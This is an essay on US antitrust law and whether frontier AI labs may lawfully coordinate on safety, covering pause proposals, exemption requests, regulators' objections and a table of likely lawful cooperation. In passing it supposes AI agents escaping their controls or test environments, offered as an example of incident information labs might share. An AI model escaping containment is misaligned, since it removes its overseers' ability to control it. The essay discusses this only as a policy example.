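The legal question came up well before the lawsuit. In June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

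Senators had meanwhile tried a quicker route. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. When the subscribers sued in September, they could still point out that Congress had enacted no exemption.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought government mediation would help but was not necessary. Altman thought OpenAI could begin without an exemption, but the two were partly discussing different things. Two labs could probably share information about how an agent escaped its controls without a waiver, but they would need one, or a statute, to agree on how long each will wait before training its next model.

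The size of the request is also in dispute. Amodei called the waiver narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business, a "moat" is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made a similar charge on September 15. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public sign of how the administration viewed Amodei's pitch. Ferguson worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established firms stop competing with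 each other. Each policy would make the other more profitable for those firms, because a cartel is easier to sustain when nobody can enter and undercut it.

The concern is sound in principle, and more pressing because there are so few labs. How serious it is depends on what the exemption covers. Letting labs agree on launch dates could be worth billions, but sharing reports of dangerous incidents would do little to protect anyone's market share. Amodei's proposed regulations would also shield large labs from competition less than Ferguson feared, because they would spare small developers.

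The request for an exemption drew opposition from both left and right. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and frequent critic of technology companies, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the left-leaning *Washington Monthly*, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

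Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most still opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One respondent feared that an exemption written by Congress would be incoherent. Another cited the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

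In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to block approval of plastic conduit, a cheaper rival product. The proposal to approve it lost by four votes. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but the court refused to treat packing the meeting as protected lobbying. A frontier lab could misuse a safety standard the same way, for example by writing a test that open-weight models can't pass, whatever their actual risk.

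The Chamber's respondents disagreed about whether courts may weigh safety. Several were confident that the rule of reason could separate legitimate cooperation from a disguised cartel. One objected that this would require agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and antitrust officials lack the expertise to do. That objection is hard to answer when the agreement is to slow down. Even if existing law can handle such an agreement, courts might still strike it down.

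New guidance would fill a gap, because the FTC and the Justice Department have withdrawn their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked whether to issue new ones, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, was among those that responded. Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a specific plan. Speed matters because the labs' leads are so short. The two agencies can work quickly when they choose to. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer questions about public-health projects within seven days.

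### Cooperation that is probably lawful already

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Most of the Chamber's panel would presumably agree, since they thought existing law could allow legitimate cooperation. The table applies the statutes and cases to the kinds of cooperation labs have discussed.

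| What the labs do together | Likely position under US law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the government for regulation | Lawful | The Supreme Court protects joint lobbying |
| Warn each other about attacks, security flaws and dangerous incidents | Probably lawful | In 2014 the agencies said that well-designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns |
| Research safety methods | Probably lawful | A 1984 statute guarantees joint research the rule of reason |
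| Develop tests through an open standards body | Probably lawful if labs stay free to do more | Shared tests help buyers compare products |
| Agree on minimum safeguards for every release | Uncertain | The agreement may improve products, but it may also delay them or exclude rivals |
| Agree on launch dates, a training pause or a limit on capability | Probably unlawful without legislation | The agreement directly limits what the labs offer |

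Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. A 2004 law gave similar protection to standards bodies, though not to the companies that take part in them.

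How labs exchange information matters as much as what the information is about. An engineer can tell a rival how an agent escaped from a test environment without mentioning when the next model will launch. Embedded evaluators pose a harder problem, because they would know each lab's training schedule. If the same evaluators worked at several labs and passed those schedules along, they could help the labs slow down together without any executive speaking to another. They could avoid this by reporting broken safety commitments to the public or a regulator and keeping commercial plans confidential, but they would then be less useful for reassuring a lab that its rivals had slowed down.

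The president's signature on the White House accord of September 29 doesn't remove the legal risk, because officials can't exempt an arrangement from antitrust law by approving of it. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about their joint effort to raise petrol prices. The accord is still fairly safe for the companies because its known requirements don't limit how quickly they may train or release models.

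A statute could lawfully impose such a limit. If Congress set the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, each lab would have to observe it whatever its rivals thought, so the labs would not need to agree on one.
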